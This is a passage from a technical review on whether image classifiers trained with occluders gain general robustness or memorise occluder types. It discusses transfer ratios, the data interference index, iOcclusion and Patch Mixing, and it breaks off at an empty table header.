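The occluder families should therefore cover the same share of the object, in both training and testing, over a range of severities. This is especially important because Gijzen and colleagues found that networks do best near their training severity. Occluders with equal coverage can still differ in difficulty. A fence that hides 30% of a dog leaves some of every part visible, while a square of the same area can hide the whole head. Kang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by choosing strengths at which networks trained against each attack had similar accuracies. An occlusion study could match its families by area and then by difficulty, and check whether the conclusion holds under both.

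Differences in training time can also distort the comparison. When Geirhos and colleagues added uniform noise to the training of their single-distortion networks, accuracy improved, even on a few distortions absent from training. But the new networks had trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100, and doubling the passes also helped a network trained on uniform noise alone. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their standard network as many extra passes on clean pictures. An occlusion study should do the same for its baseline, A(0, j). The networks should also have nearly equal clean accuracy, because a better classifier tends to score higher in every column for reasons unrelated to occlusion.

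Another problem is that an occluder absent from training can still closely resemble one that was present. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, devised a way to measure such resemblance. They take a network trained without the alterations under study and record how an alteration t changes its feature vector φ, averaged over many pictures:

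f(t) = average over pictures x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

These are the feature differences that Cen and colleagues used for training, now serving as a description of the alteration. The "minimal sample distance" is the distance from the average test corruption c to the nearest alteration a in a large sample from training:

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

Mintun and colleagues used the nearest alteration rather than the average one because a few relevant examples can be enough to lower error. When they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. An occluder family therefore counts as unseen only if it is completely absent from training.

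They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations, such as shifts and colour changes. For 12 of 15 test corruptions, networks generally made fewer errors when their training alterations were more like the corruption, with a rank correlation between distance and error above 0.6. They also assembled a set of corruptions dissimilar to ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary network. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise inside a square patch and is close to occlusion training, cut the error from 58.1% to 49.3% on ImageNet-C, but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the dissimilar set.

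One corruption in the dissimilar set hides parts of the picture in a checkerboard pattern. Of the methods tested, only AutoAugment, a learned mixture of alterations, did well on it. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this is because AutoAugment's shifts and rotations leave empty areas in the training pictures that resemble the hidden squares. If so, training can include a form of occlusion that nobody intended.

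An occlusion study could plot each transfer ratio against this distance. As the occluder families become less alike, the ratio should fall more steeply if the classifier memorised occluders than if it learned a general skill. The distance measure is imperfect, since it placed noise made of dark pixels far from noise made of bright pixels, so researchers should also look at the pictures.

Finally, each cell needs several training runs, because networks trained in the same way from different random starting points differ slightly in accuracy. Mintun and colleagues averaged five runs on ImageNet and ten on CIFAR-10. If each accuracy in the invented example varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the ratio of 0.5 would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the matched gain were 3 points instead of 30, the ratio's standard deviation would be about 0.4, which would make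 the ratio useless.

### Changing the occluder one property at a time

Even a well-controlled grid does not show which property of an occluder the network has learned, because families often differ in several ways at once. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, always combined uniform noise with a conversion to greyscale and a cut in contrast to 30%. To find out which property matters, researchers need to vary one of shape, fill, position and severity while keeping the other three fixed.

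The digit experiment described earlier tested the effect of position by placing boxes on the right in training and on the left in testing. Gijzen and colleagues varied the fill, putting flat grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble inside the same kind of irregular mask. Vegetation and rubble reduced the performance of a network without occlusion training more than smoke or grey did, although they hid no more of the car. Repeating this test with a separate network trained on each fill would show how much of the gain from matching training and test occlusions depends on a familiar texture.

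In *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects*, Coggan and Tong (2024) trained one network on images occluded by plain artificial shapes, another with plain silhouettes of real objects, and a third with those objects in their own textures. All three networks beat one trained without occluders. But Coggan and Tong acknowledge a confound, because the resemblance between training and test occluders strongly predicts the differences in accuracy.

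Varying the number of distinct masks tests memorisation more directly. Researchers could train networks with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and unlimited masks from one family, keeping the severity and the total number of covered pictures the same. They would then test each network on its training masks, new masks from the same family and masks from other families, always using new photographs. If the network had stored individual masks, accuracy would be higher on the training masks than on new ones from the same family, and this gap would shrink as the number of training masks grew. If it had learned a rule for the whole family, such as "ignore flat squares", the gap would close but accuracy on other families would stay low.

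Mintun and colleagues treat the alterations applied to images as a small training set, separate from the images, and argue that researchers should hold some back for testing. ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, and several training methods combine only about ten basic alterations. By that count, a study that uses a million photographs and one kind of black square has only one training example of occlusion.

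### Showing the occluder without the object

Rong and colleagues use an identity to separate the class clues in the mask, described earlier, from those in the picture. I(a; b) stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing a reveals about b, and a vertical bar means "once this is known". For a covered picture x', a mask m and a class y:

I(x'; y) = I(x'; y | m) + I(m; y) − I(m; y | x')

The left side is all the information about the class in the covered picture. On the right, the first term is the information the picture adds once the mask is known, and the second is the information in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask would still add if the covered picture were already known. This term is zero when the fill makes the mask obvious, as a colour used only for covered pixels does, and the total then includes everything the mask reveals about the class.

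The simplest check is to train a new classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did. With randomly placed occluders, any accuracy above chance indicates that the masks leak information about the class. Researchers who evaluate explanations of classifiers still have to correct for such leaks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) does so with a procedure from Rong and colleagues that fills in the removed pixels to make the mask harder to detect.

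A second version of the test shows the trained network the occluders on an empty background and records its predictions. Even randomly placed occluders can resemble an object. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that blacking out scattered 16-pixel squares reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy faster than hiding the most informative regions first, because the scattered squares resembled a maze or a crossword. Pretraining with grey-masked pictures greatly reduced the damage from masking, but the paper argues that such training does not stop a network from using a mask's shape as evidence. If occlusion training removes the false "crossword" predictions for black squares but not for white ones, the network has learned something specific to the fill colour.

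### Scrambling the visible parts

To test whether a network uses how the parts fit together or just adds up local evidence, researchers can cut each occluded image into tiles and shuffle the visible ones. They can then compare the gain from occlusion training with and without shuffling. None of the earlier tests separates these two explanations.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that occlusion training raises accuracy on intact covered pictures from 50% to 80%. If it also raises accuracy on the scrambled versions by 30 points, from 35% to 65%, the gain does not depend on arrangement. If accuracy on the scrambled versions rises only from 35% to 37%, most of the gain depends on arrangement. The comparison has to be between gains because a standard network may already use arrangement, and the cut edges could confuse any network, so a fall in accuracy after scrambling is weak evidence by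 itself. Accuracy on the scrambled pictures must also stay well above chance, or the experiment could not detect a difference.

The experiment needs several tile sizes, because large tiles can keep a whole wheel or face intact, while small ones destroy the parts along with their arrangement. Architecture matters too, since *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* cites evidence that vision transformers tolerate shuffled patches better than convolutional networks do. The image pairs in *Visual Anagrams*, in which the same pieces form two different animals, offer a stricter test. If the same pieces were covered in both pictures, a network that only adds up evidence from separate pieces would have to give the same answer for both, and at least one answer would be wrong.

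## Can the occlusion score itself mislead?

An occluder hides part of the object and adds edges, colours and textures of its own, which may resemble another class. Either effect can cause errors, and accuracy on occluded images does not separate them. A low score could mean that the network needed the hidden part to classify the object, or that the visible part was enough but the occluder's own features changed the prediction.

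Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, imagine two networks that tell cats from trucks. One recognises cats only by their pointy ears, while the other uses the whole animal. If an occluder covers the ears, the first network fails because it lacks the information it needs. If that occluder is a large rectangle, its horizontal and vertical edges may lead the second network to classify the cat as a truck, even though enough of the cat is visible. Both networks then get the same score, but Marcu and Prügel-Bennett would still call the second one robust to occlusion, because the missing ears did not cause its mistake. Anyone who needs to recognise cats behind rectangular signs could reasonably reject that definition of robustness.

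### How much of the loss comes from missing information?

Retraining gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop in accuracy comes from missing information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but another ResNet-50, trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels was therefore enough to classify most of the pictures, so missing information accounts for at most about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost.

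The original network may have lost the other 63 points because the replaced pixels misled it, or because it had never learned to use such sparse evidence. Retraining fixes both problems at once, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Rong and colleagues found that retraining can also let a network exploit the shape of the mask. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a bias related to blurriness when researchers use retraining to rank methods of explaining a network's decisions. That bias matters less here because Hooker and colleagues chose these pixels at random.

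Training on occluded images and then testing with the same kind of occlusion is much the same procedure as this retraining. A large gain on that test may therefore come mainly from the network learning that the fill carries no information. Hooker and colleagues argue that researchers can treat a fill as uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way.

Retraining also produces a different network, so it reveals little about how robust an existing one is. Some methods avoid this by removing pixels without putting anything in their place. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, did this with a vision transformer by leaving out the hidden image patches. The network's predictions mostly stayed the same even when large parts of the image were missing. They could not do this with a ResNet-50, so they blacked the patches out, and its predictions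 drifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the object.

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a similar method for convolutional networks. Each layer uses only the visible region and fills a narrow border around it with the average of neighbouring values. A ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet when this method removed half of each picture's 16-pixel squares. Its accuracy averaged 58% across all amounts of removal, compared with 24% when the removed squares were grey and 18% when they were black. All three versions hid the same content, so the black squares themselves caused the 40-point difference between 58% and 18%.

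The fill colour can also influence which wrong class the network predicts. In the same experiments, blacking out a prairie grouse often led the network to predict "black grouse".

### The data interference index

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett use the term data interference for cases where an alteration adds features that a network associates with a particular class. They measure it in four steps:

1. Train five copies of the network from different random starting points.
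2. For each copy and each class, count the test pictures that the copy wrongly assigns to that class, with and without the occluder. Take the difference, keep only increases, and scale them by the number of classes.
3. Find the class k with the largest average increase across the five copies.
4. Multiply that class's average share of the added errors by its average increase.

Writing e(c, r) for the scaled increase for class c in copy r, the index is

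DI = average over r of [e(k, r) / Σ e(c, r)] × average over r of e(k, r)

where the sum runs over all classes. If "truck" took 60% of the added errors in every copy and its average scaled increase was 2 (both figures invented), the index would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

The five copies matter because a network outputs a label even when it cannot recognise the object. If one copy favours "truck" and another "ship", the preference may be an accident of training, but if all five favour "truck", the occluder probably resembles a truck. No threshold separates high values from low ones, but ordinary networks scored only 0.09 on pictures with mild Gaussian noise.

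The table shows the index for large patches on CIFAR-10. The patterned patches came from CIFAR-100 pictures.

| Training | Black patches | Patterned patches |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing of pictures | 1.25 | 0.18 |
| Mixup (blends whole pictures) | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| FMix (mixes along irregular blobs) | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| CutMix (pastes in a rectangle) | 2.20 | 0.08 |

*On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion* (Marcu, 2022), a shorter paper on the same problem, reports that the most common wrong answer for ordinary and Mixup networks was "truck". Removing that class and retraining did not solve the problem, because ordinary networks then favoured "ship".

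CutMix has the highest index for black patches and the lowest for patterned ones. Occluder memorisation would predict this difference, because CutMix's training patches come from other photographs and so resemble patterned patches more than black ones. But the index also fell from 1.25 to 0.18 for networks with no occlusion training, so familiarity with the patches cannot be the whole explanation. Large black patches may simply look more like trucks.

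A high index need not mean low accuracy either. When a patch covers most of the picture, every network is guessing. One that always guesses "truck" gets a high index, but may be no less accurate than one that spreads its guesses evenly. The CutMix value also varied considerably between copies, with a spread of 0.81.

The index also depends on the test procedure. Those patches had nominal sizes of 70% to 100% of the picture and could extend beyond its edge. When Marcu and Prügel-Bennett kept the black patches inside the picture and varied their size from 10% to 100%, the ordinary network had the highest index, 5.71, compared with 2.88 for CutMix. The index is therefore good evidence that interference occurs, but it is not a reliable way to tell which training method suffers most from it.

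Some interference is also easy to correct. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. When black patches covered parts of a scan, the model was biased towards "healthy" even if the tumour was still visible. They added one linear layer after the network's outputs and trained only that layer to reproduce the network's answers on clean scans. This greatly reduced the bias without lowering accuracy. A network's answers on covered pictures can therefore become less biased without the network learning anything new about the objects.

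### Why a rectangle favours some training methods

Many studies measure robustness as accuracy on test pictures with a rectangle pasted over them. This favours networks that were trained with rectangles. Cutout and CutMix put straight edges into training pictures of every class, so networks learn not to treat those edges as evidence for any particular class. Mixup doesn't train networks to do this, so part of CutMix's advantage on these tests may come from having learned to ignore rectangles.

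The patch's colours also affect the score. With 30% of each CIFAR-10 picture covered by black patches, FMix scored 82.7% and ordinary training 40.6%, a gap of 42 points. With patterned patches, the gap shrank to 30 points because FMix fell to 78.0% and ordinary training rose to 48.0%.

In Gijzen and colleagues' experiments on cars, by contrast, vegetation and rubble impaired classification more than plain grey did. Maps of the regions that most influenced the network may explain the difference. These regions stayed on the visible car under grey occluders but often shifted to the occluder when it was vegetation or rubble. The two studies used very different networks and images, and together they suggest that no fill is neutral for every network.

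Accuracy under occlusion also depends on how accurate the classifier was on unoccluded images. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett split CIFAR-100 into typical and unusual images, using the memorisation method of Feldman and Zhang. The same network looked much more robust on the typical images, but it had started with higher accuracy on them, and occlusion reduced accuracy at the same rate in both groups. Reporting the drop from clean accuracy would fix this problem, but not the problem of misleading edges.

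### iOcclusion

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett propose a score called iOcclusion (for "interplay occlusion"), which compares accuracy on training pictures and test pictures. Writing A for accuracy and p for the percentage of pixels covered, the score is

iOcclusion(p) = |A(training, p) − A(test, p)| / |A(training, clean) − A(test, clean)|

They choose the covered pixels with Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which regions contributed most to a network's answer. For each batch, they cover either the most or the least important p% of pixels, with equal probability.

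The reasoning is that a robust network should still recognise its training pictures when a small part is covered, so it keeps its higher accuracy on them. A fragile network fails on both sets, so the accuracy gap between them closes. The denominator adjusts for the gap on uncovered pictures.

The accuracies in this table are invented. Each network has 100% accuracy on clean training pictures and 95% on clean test pictures, a gap of 5 points.

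| Network | Covered training pictures | Covered test pictures | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 41% | 40% | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Robust | 85% | 80% | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| Recognises training pictures from fragments | 90% | 75% | 15/5 = 3.0 |
| Equally good on old and new pictures | 90% | 89% | 1/5 = 0.2 |

The score works as intended for the fragile and robust networks. But the network that has memorised fragments of its training pictures scores three times as high as the robust one, despite doing worse on new pictures. The network with the best accuracy on new pictures gets the same score as the fragile one, because the gap between its accuracy on training pictures and on new ones is also small. A score above 1 means that occlusion reduced accuracy more on new pictures than on training pictures. This happened with FMix at 30% coverage, where the gap grew from 4.6 to 7.3 points.

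Marcu and Prügel-Bennett tested the memorisation problem directly by giving the CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels and training networks until they had learned almost all of them. Random labels could not teach the networks what cats or trucks look like, and their accuracy on new pictures was at chance. Yet with half of each picture covered, the network trained with FMix had an iOcclusion score of 48, compared with 15 for an ordinary network. An FMix network trained on correct labels scored 82. These scores appear to be percentages.

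Marcu and Prügel-Bennett count this in favour of iOcclusion, because it detects a difference that test accuracy misses. The difference is probably real, since the FMix network seems better at recognising its own training pictures from fragments, although its score had a spread of about 20. But whether occlusion training teaches a network about objects depends on how the network handles new ones, and test accuracy correctly showed that both networks were at chance on those.

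iOcclusion does have the advantage of depending less on the fill. The ordinary network scored 0.19 with black patches and 0.21 with patterned ones, and FMix scored 1.51 and 1.46. It is a useful supplement to accuracy on new pictures, but a poor replacement for it.

### What happens with only three training masks?

FMix normally draws new masks throughout training, but Marcu and Prügel-Bennett made a version that draws three masks at the start and reuses them. They wanted a network robust to missing information but still sensitive to a rectangle's edges. Marcu also tested a version with a single mask. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 30% of each image covered.

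| Training | Accuracy, black patches | Accuracy, patterned patches | iOcclusion, patterned patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 40.6% | 48.0% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 52.6% | 58.7% | 0.57 |
| CutMix | 82.4% | 76.6% | 1.09 |
| FMix, one fixed mask | 53.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| FMix, three fixed masks | 66.4% | 60.8% | 1.20 |
| FMix, endlessly varied masks | 82.7% | 78.0% | 1.46 |

With patterned patches, the three-mask network's accuracy is close to Mixup's, but its iOcclusion score is close to those of CutMix and full FMix. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett conclude that accuracy is a biased measure. In their interpretation, the network handles missing information well, but the patch's edges mislead it and lower its accuracy.

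A simpler reading is that training with three masks gives less general robustness than training with unlimited masks. Accuracy on black patches rises from 53.5% with one mask to 66.4% with three and 82.7% with unlimited masks, as expected if variety makes the skill general. Even by iOcclusion, training with one mask gives less robustness than training with three, with scores of 0.63 and 1.45 on black patches. The three-mask network's accuracy on patterned patches had a spread of about 5 points across five runs. Each run drew its own masks, so part of that spread may reflect which masks were drawn. The 17-point shortfall against full FMix is still too large to attribute to chance.

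The interference index does not fit the bias explanation very well either. In this test it was 0.39 for the three-mask network and 0.98 for Mixup. If interference were the main limit on the three-mask network's accuracy, that network should have clearly beaten Mixup, but it was only 2 points ahead. This evidence is only suggestive, because the index is not measured in points of accuracy.

The two readings also overlap, because a network that has not learned to ignore a rectangle's edges is less robust to rectangles, whatever the reason. Testing the three-mask network on new irregular blobs would help distinguish them. High accuracy would mean its weakness is limited to rectangles, which would support Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, while low accuracy would mean that three masks had not taught the network a general skill.

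### Training a network to ignore the distraction

Patch Mixing is meant to train networks to ignore misleading content. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) divide a training picture into a 7-by-7 grid and replace randomly chosen squares with squares from another picture. They mix the labels as CutMix does, but scatter the foreign content instead of inserting it as one rectangle. They call the ability to ignore such squares "patch selectivity".

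Under standard training, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, lost far more accuracy than Swin, a vision transformer of similar size and clean accuracy, as foreign squares filled more of the picture. Training with Patch Mixing brought ConvNeXt level with the standard-trained Swin, but the test used the same kind of occlusion as Patch Mixing.

To test other occluders, Lee and colleagues built two datasets:

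- **Superimposed Masked Dataset (SMD).** They pasted objects from outside ImageNet's classes, such as drones, popcorn and virtual-reality headsets, over ImageNet test pictures. The objects cover about 10%, 20% or 30% of the picture.
- **Realistic Occlusion Dataset (ROD).** They photographed more than 40 household objects from 16 classes on a table. A red or blue block or piece of cardboard stood in front of each one, in 12 positions from left to right.

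The arrows in the table go from standard training to Patch Mixing. For ROD, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the model's top five predictions.

| Network | Clean ImageNet | SMD | ROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.1% → 82.1% | 47.6% → 48.9% | 40.4% → 42.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | 83.1% → 83.2% | 49.4% → 50.1% | 48.4% → 48.4% |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.2% → 81.3% | 56.5% → 57.2% | 41.9% → 40.2% |
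| Swin-Small | 83.2% → 82.9% | 60.4% → 60.2% | 44.3% → 48.2% |

Standard ConvNeXt-Tiny was 8.9 points behind standard Swin-Tiny on SMD, and Patch Mixing closed only 1.3 points of that gap. Anyone who looked only at the foreign-square test would have greatly overestimated the benefit. The gains may be small partly because the standard recipe already included Random Erasing, which Lee and colleagues switched off when they added Patch Mixing, so the comparison is between two versions of occlusion training.

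Lee and colleagues conclude that Patch Mixing helps convolutional networks but not transformers, which already have the ability it trains. The ROD results don't fit this conclusion well, because the largest gain, 3.9 points, was for Swin-Small, a transformer. But ROD has only about 500 photographs of occluded objects, and the paper gives one accuracy per network with no spread across training runs, so differences of this size may be due to chance. A separate question is whether networks rank in the same order on pasted occluders as on real ones.

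### Shuffled pictures have the same problem

Interference also complicates the scrambling test described earlier, because shuffling creates straight edges where the tiles meet. When Marcu and Prügel-Bennett shuffled CIFAR-10 pictures in a 4-by-4 grid, the predictions of ordinary networks again shifted towards "truck". Their interference index was 2.82, compared with 0.31 for networks trained with CutMix.

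They then checked whether shuffled accuracy tracks the use of shape, using pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, chose the class of the shape about equally often with ordinary training (10.6%) and with CutMix (10.5%), but their accuracy on shuffled pictures was 13.5% with ordinary training and 42.3% with CutMix. A large difference in shuffled accuracy can therefore arise without a measurable difference in how much the networks rely on shape.

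Lee and colleagues also found that Patch Mixing made ConvNeXt much better at recognising shuffled pictures, by more than 20 points when the tiles were small. They conclude that the network had come to rely less on spatial structure. If so, the training moved the network away from learning object structure and towards adding up local evidence. But Patch Mixing also fills the training pictures with tile edges, so the network may instead have learned to ignore those edges. A useful control would leave the same narrow gaps between tiles in both intact and shuffled pictures, so that both contain similar edges.

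### When to test known occluders directly

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett designed iOcclusion for settings where nobody knows what the occluders will be. They suggest that where only a few objects can block the view, as in a factory or a clinic, testing the classifier directly with those objects could be safer.

In such places, interference is part of the risk, so the score should include it. If a robot arm regularly passes in front of a camera and its edges make the network report the wrong part, it hardly matters whether the network had enough information to be right. The right test is accuracy on new pictures with that arm in its usual positions and at its usual sizes. Training on the same arm is also reasonable, because a network that had only memorised it would still work until someone installed a different arm.

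## Do the gains carry over to occluders not seen in training?

Some of the gain carries over, but the amount depends on the occluders used in training. Networks trained on simple geometric shapes often improve on similar shapes but remain weak when a photographed object covers the target. Training on pasted objects seems to transfer more widely. Few studies have tested transfer both from shapes to objects and from objects to shapes, and the most complete of them studied body pose estimation rather than object classification.

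### Geometric shapes against natural objects

For classifiers, the most direct evidence comes from the April 2026 preprint *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks*. It covers convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on clear images only, on images with artificial occluders (geometric shapes), or on images with natural occluders (objects cut out of photographs). Thirty people provided a comparison.

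Networks trained with geometric shapes as occluders "remained vulnerable to natural occlusion", and their performance was less like people's than that of networks trained with natural occluders. The preprint concludes that the common artificial occluders are unsuitable for measuring or producing robustness to real-world occlusion.

Occluder memorisation predicts this failure, but a network can improve a good deal and still be vulnerable. In the earlier invented example, a network that made half of the possible gain on leaves still misclassified about a third of the leafy pictures. The finding is therefore evidence against full transfer from shapes to natural objects, but not against partial transfer.

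David Coggan and Frank Tong appear to have written the preprint. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 work by Coggan and Tong for the benefits of natural occluder shapes and textures, and the preprint's design closely follows the pair's 2024 study.

In that earlier study, Coggan and Tong compared four copies of CORnet-S trained to classify ImageNet pictures. CORnet-S is a convolutional network with recurrent connections, which let it process its own intermediate results again. One copy was trained without occluders, and the other three were trained with plain artificial shapes, plain silhouettes and textured objects, respectively, as occluders.

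The test used 752 greyscale pictures from eight categories. Some had no occluder, and the rest had one of nine types. Eight types were computer-generated, including bars, polka dots and mud splashes, and the ninth came from photographs of objects. All the test occluders were plain black or white and left between 10% and 80% of the object visible. The 30 people saw each picture for a tenth of a second, then saw a noise pattern, and then chose one of the eight categories.

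All three kinds of occlusion training raised accuracy. Coggan and Tong also measured how human-like each network was by correlating its accuracies across the occluder types and colours with each person's. A network scores well on this measure if it does worst on the same occluders as people do, whatever its overall accuracy. Training on artificial shapes did not significantly change the correlation. Training on natural outlines in flat colour raised it, and adding natural textures raised it further, but even the best network accounted for only half of the explainable variation in the human results.

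*Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like recognition* (Coggan and Tong, 2024), a conference abstract from the same year, added a second measure of whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same individual pictures. Training on natural occluders improved both measures. Training on artificial shapes improved the agreement on individual pictures but worsened the match across occluder types. This is roughly what one would expect if the network had become better at recognising covered objects in general but had improved most on occluders similar to its training shapes.

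### How far does the preprint remove the confound?

In the 2024 study, the resemblance between training and test occluders predicted accuracy so well that Coggan and Tong called for a further test with occluders unlike any used in training.

The confound probably affects the human-likeness scores too, though Coggan and Tong raised it only for accuracy. Extra accuracy on a familiar occluder changes a network's profile across the nine types, so a network trained on bars could score as less human-like just because it had become unusually accurate on bars.

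The preprint's main finding removes part of this problem because it no longer depends on a single architecture and concerns networks trained on shapes and tested on natural objects, so familiarity with the occluders did not help them. Familiarity did help the networks trained on natural occluders, however, so the resemblance between training and test occluders could alone explain why they did better. A fairer comparison would also test the naturally trained networks on geometric shapes, and both groups on a third family of occluders that was not used to train either. If the naturally trained networks did better in those tests too, resemblance would no longer be a good explanation.

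### A grid of occluders for body pose

Sárándi, Linder and colleagues (2018) tested transfer in both directions in *How Robust is 3D Human Pose Estimation to Occlusion?* Their network estimates the 3D position of each of a person's joints from a single photograph. The error is the average distance in millimetres between the estimated and true joint positions, after aligning the two skeletons at the pelvis.

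The experiment compared copies of a ResNet-50-based network trained with black circles, one black rectangle, several black rectangles, black bars, objects cut from photographs, or a mixture of these. It meets several of the earlier conditions for a fair test, since each kind of training covered a similar number of pixels, half of the training frames had no added occlusion, and the pasted objects differed between training and testing. The test occluders covered up to 70% of the box around the person.

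| Training occluders | Result on covered test pictures | Error with no occluder added |
|---|---|---|
| None | Error rises quickly | 63.3 mm |
| One black rectangle | Robust to several rectangles, much less to other types | 56.1 mm |
| Several black rectangles | Slightly better, but still weak on other types | 56.5 mm |
| Black circles | Robust to all the geometric shapes, barely better on pasted objects | 56.8 mm |
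| Pasted objects | Robust to geometric shapes and to new pasted objects | 55.8 mm |
| Mixture | Robust to every type tested | 56.1 mm |

The network trained on circles and the one trained on pasted objects differed by only 1 mm on pictures without added occluders, so the circle-trained network's weaker performance with pasted objects does not show that it was worse in general.

The two failures of transfer have different causes. Rectangles and circles were both solid black, so a network that had learned to ignore black regions should have coped with either. But training on rectangles gave little protection against circles, so the network had learned something about the occluder's shape. Circles and pasted objects differed in both shape and fill, and the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. The network trained on pasted objects handled black circles well, even though they would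 have been just as unfamiliar to it.

The strong transfer from pasted objects could be partly due to the task, which was estimating body pose rather than classifying images. A pose network has to predict the position of a hidden knee as well as a visible one, so its training directly rewards learning how a body fits together. Sárándi and colleagues credit the network trained on pasted objects with using context to place a lower leg that was almost entirely covered. A classifier can often get the right label from one visible wheel, so it has less need to learn how hidden parts are arranged. The asymmetry between pasted objects and shapes may well hold for classifiers too.

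One of their results goes against the advantage of natural occluders. Chairs are the only objects that hide people in this dataset, according to *Synthetic Occlusion Augmentation with Volumetric Heatmaps for the 2018 ECCV PoseTrack Challenge* (2018). On images of seated people, training with one black rectangle cut the error from 90.8 to 71.2 mm, while training with pasted objects cut it to 73.2 mm. This is weak evidence, because a seated person's limbs also hide one another, but the rectangle did at least as well as the pasted objects.

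### How much survives a small change of occluder?

The ImageNet experiments of Cen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the transfer ratio for classification. In the relevant test, described earlier, the new occluders came from the same categories as the training ones, which is a much smaller change than the one from circles to photographed objects.

Ordinary fine-tuning with some occluded pictures reached 43.03% on the new occluders, compared with 45.96% on familiar ones and 39.98% after fine-tuning only on clean pictures. The ratio is therefore

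(43.03 − 39.98) / (45.96 − 39.98) ≈ 0.51

Adding Cen and colleagues' feature differences gave 46.90% on the new occluders and 55.10% on the familiar ones, and the gain on the new occluders was 0.46 times the gain on the familiar ones. About half of the gain carried over in both cases, even though the new occluders were similar to the familiar ones.

These ratios could be off by a fair amount because the test with new occluders used only twenty of the thirty objects, while the clean-trained baseline comes from all thirty. Training on fewer occluders could also have reduced the gain. Cen and colleagues say that transfer between less closely related occluders needs more study.

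Two results described earlier suggest that transfer can vary widely. Patch Mixing helped a convolutional network far less with pasted objects than with squares from other images, but training with noisy rectangles helped with recognising faces partly covered by real sunglasses and scarves.

### Are natural occluders simply harder?

A network trained on occluded examples may have low accuracy behind natural objects because it memorised its training shapes, or because natural occluders are harder, since they add misleading textures and parts of their own. The car classifier that Gijzen and colleagues tested did worse behind vegetation and rubble than behind grey masks, although it was trained without occluders. Separating the two explanations requires testing a second network, trained without occlusion, on the same pictures.

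The body-pose results do include that baseline, and they suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. For the network trained without occlusion, circles caused by far the largest errors, while pasted objects were about as harmful as bars. Training on circles protected the network against circles but hardly at all against pasted objects, even though these were easier. If the network had learned a general skill limited only by difficulty, it should have improved more on pasted objects. Some doubt remains because Sárándi and colleagues could not explain why circles were so harmful.

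The car experiments offer another way to separate the explanations, because painting the occluder grey changes its appearance without revealing any more of the car. Gijzen and colleagues' method finds the occluder by comparing each part of a test picture with parts of clean reference photographs and picking out the parts that seem out of place. The classifiers were trained on grey occluders, so painting an unfamiliar bush grey makes it resemble occluders they have seen many times.

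Both the grey paint and the choice of a classifier suited to the severity contributed to the improvement. Since the paint can only remove information, the classifiers must already have been able to use the visible parts of the car, and the bush's texture was interfering. The classifiers had learned to recognise cars from partial views, but could use this ability fully only when the covered region looked like the occluders from training.

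A network trained on vegetation still did much worse than the full method, as described earlier. Some of that difference arises because the full method has several classifiers to choose between. Even so, the result suggests that vegetation remains a difficult occluder after a network has trained on it, so part of the vulnerability to natural occluders probably comes from their difficulty.

The transfer ratio partly accounts for this difficulty. If even matched training helps little with leaves, a small gain from training on squares is not much evidence of memorisation. The ratio would be the most useful figure to have for classifiers trained on geometric shapes and tested on images occluded by natural objects.

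### A repair for flat masks that failed on pasted objects

In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a different kind of remedy, one that works for flat masks, also works for pasted objects, and found a similar failure. They trained all of their models only on unoccluded pictures, so the study is not evidence about occlusion training.

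Zhu and colleagues repaired the features with a Hopfield network, which stores complete patterns and moves an incomplete pattern towards a stored one. They took the features that AlexNet computes for 500 unoccluded pictures, reduced each feature to on or off, and stored the results. For an occluded picture, the Hopfield network adjusted the features before a simple classifier chose the label. The idea is that the features of a half-hidden car resemble those of a whole car with some entries missing, which the network can fill in.

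The table shows accuracy with and without the memory. The flat masks covered more than 70% of the object on average. In the pasted-object test, two to four irrelevant objects, such as animals and furniture, usually hid 60–80% of a vehicle.

| Test pictures | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
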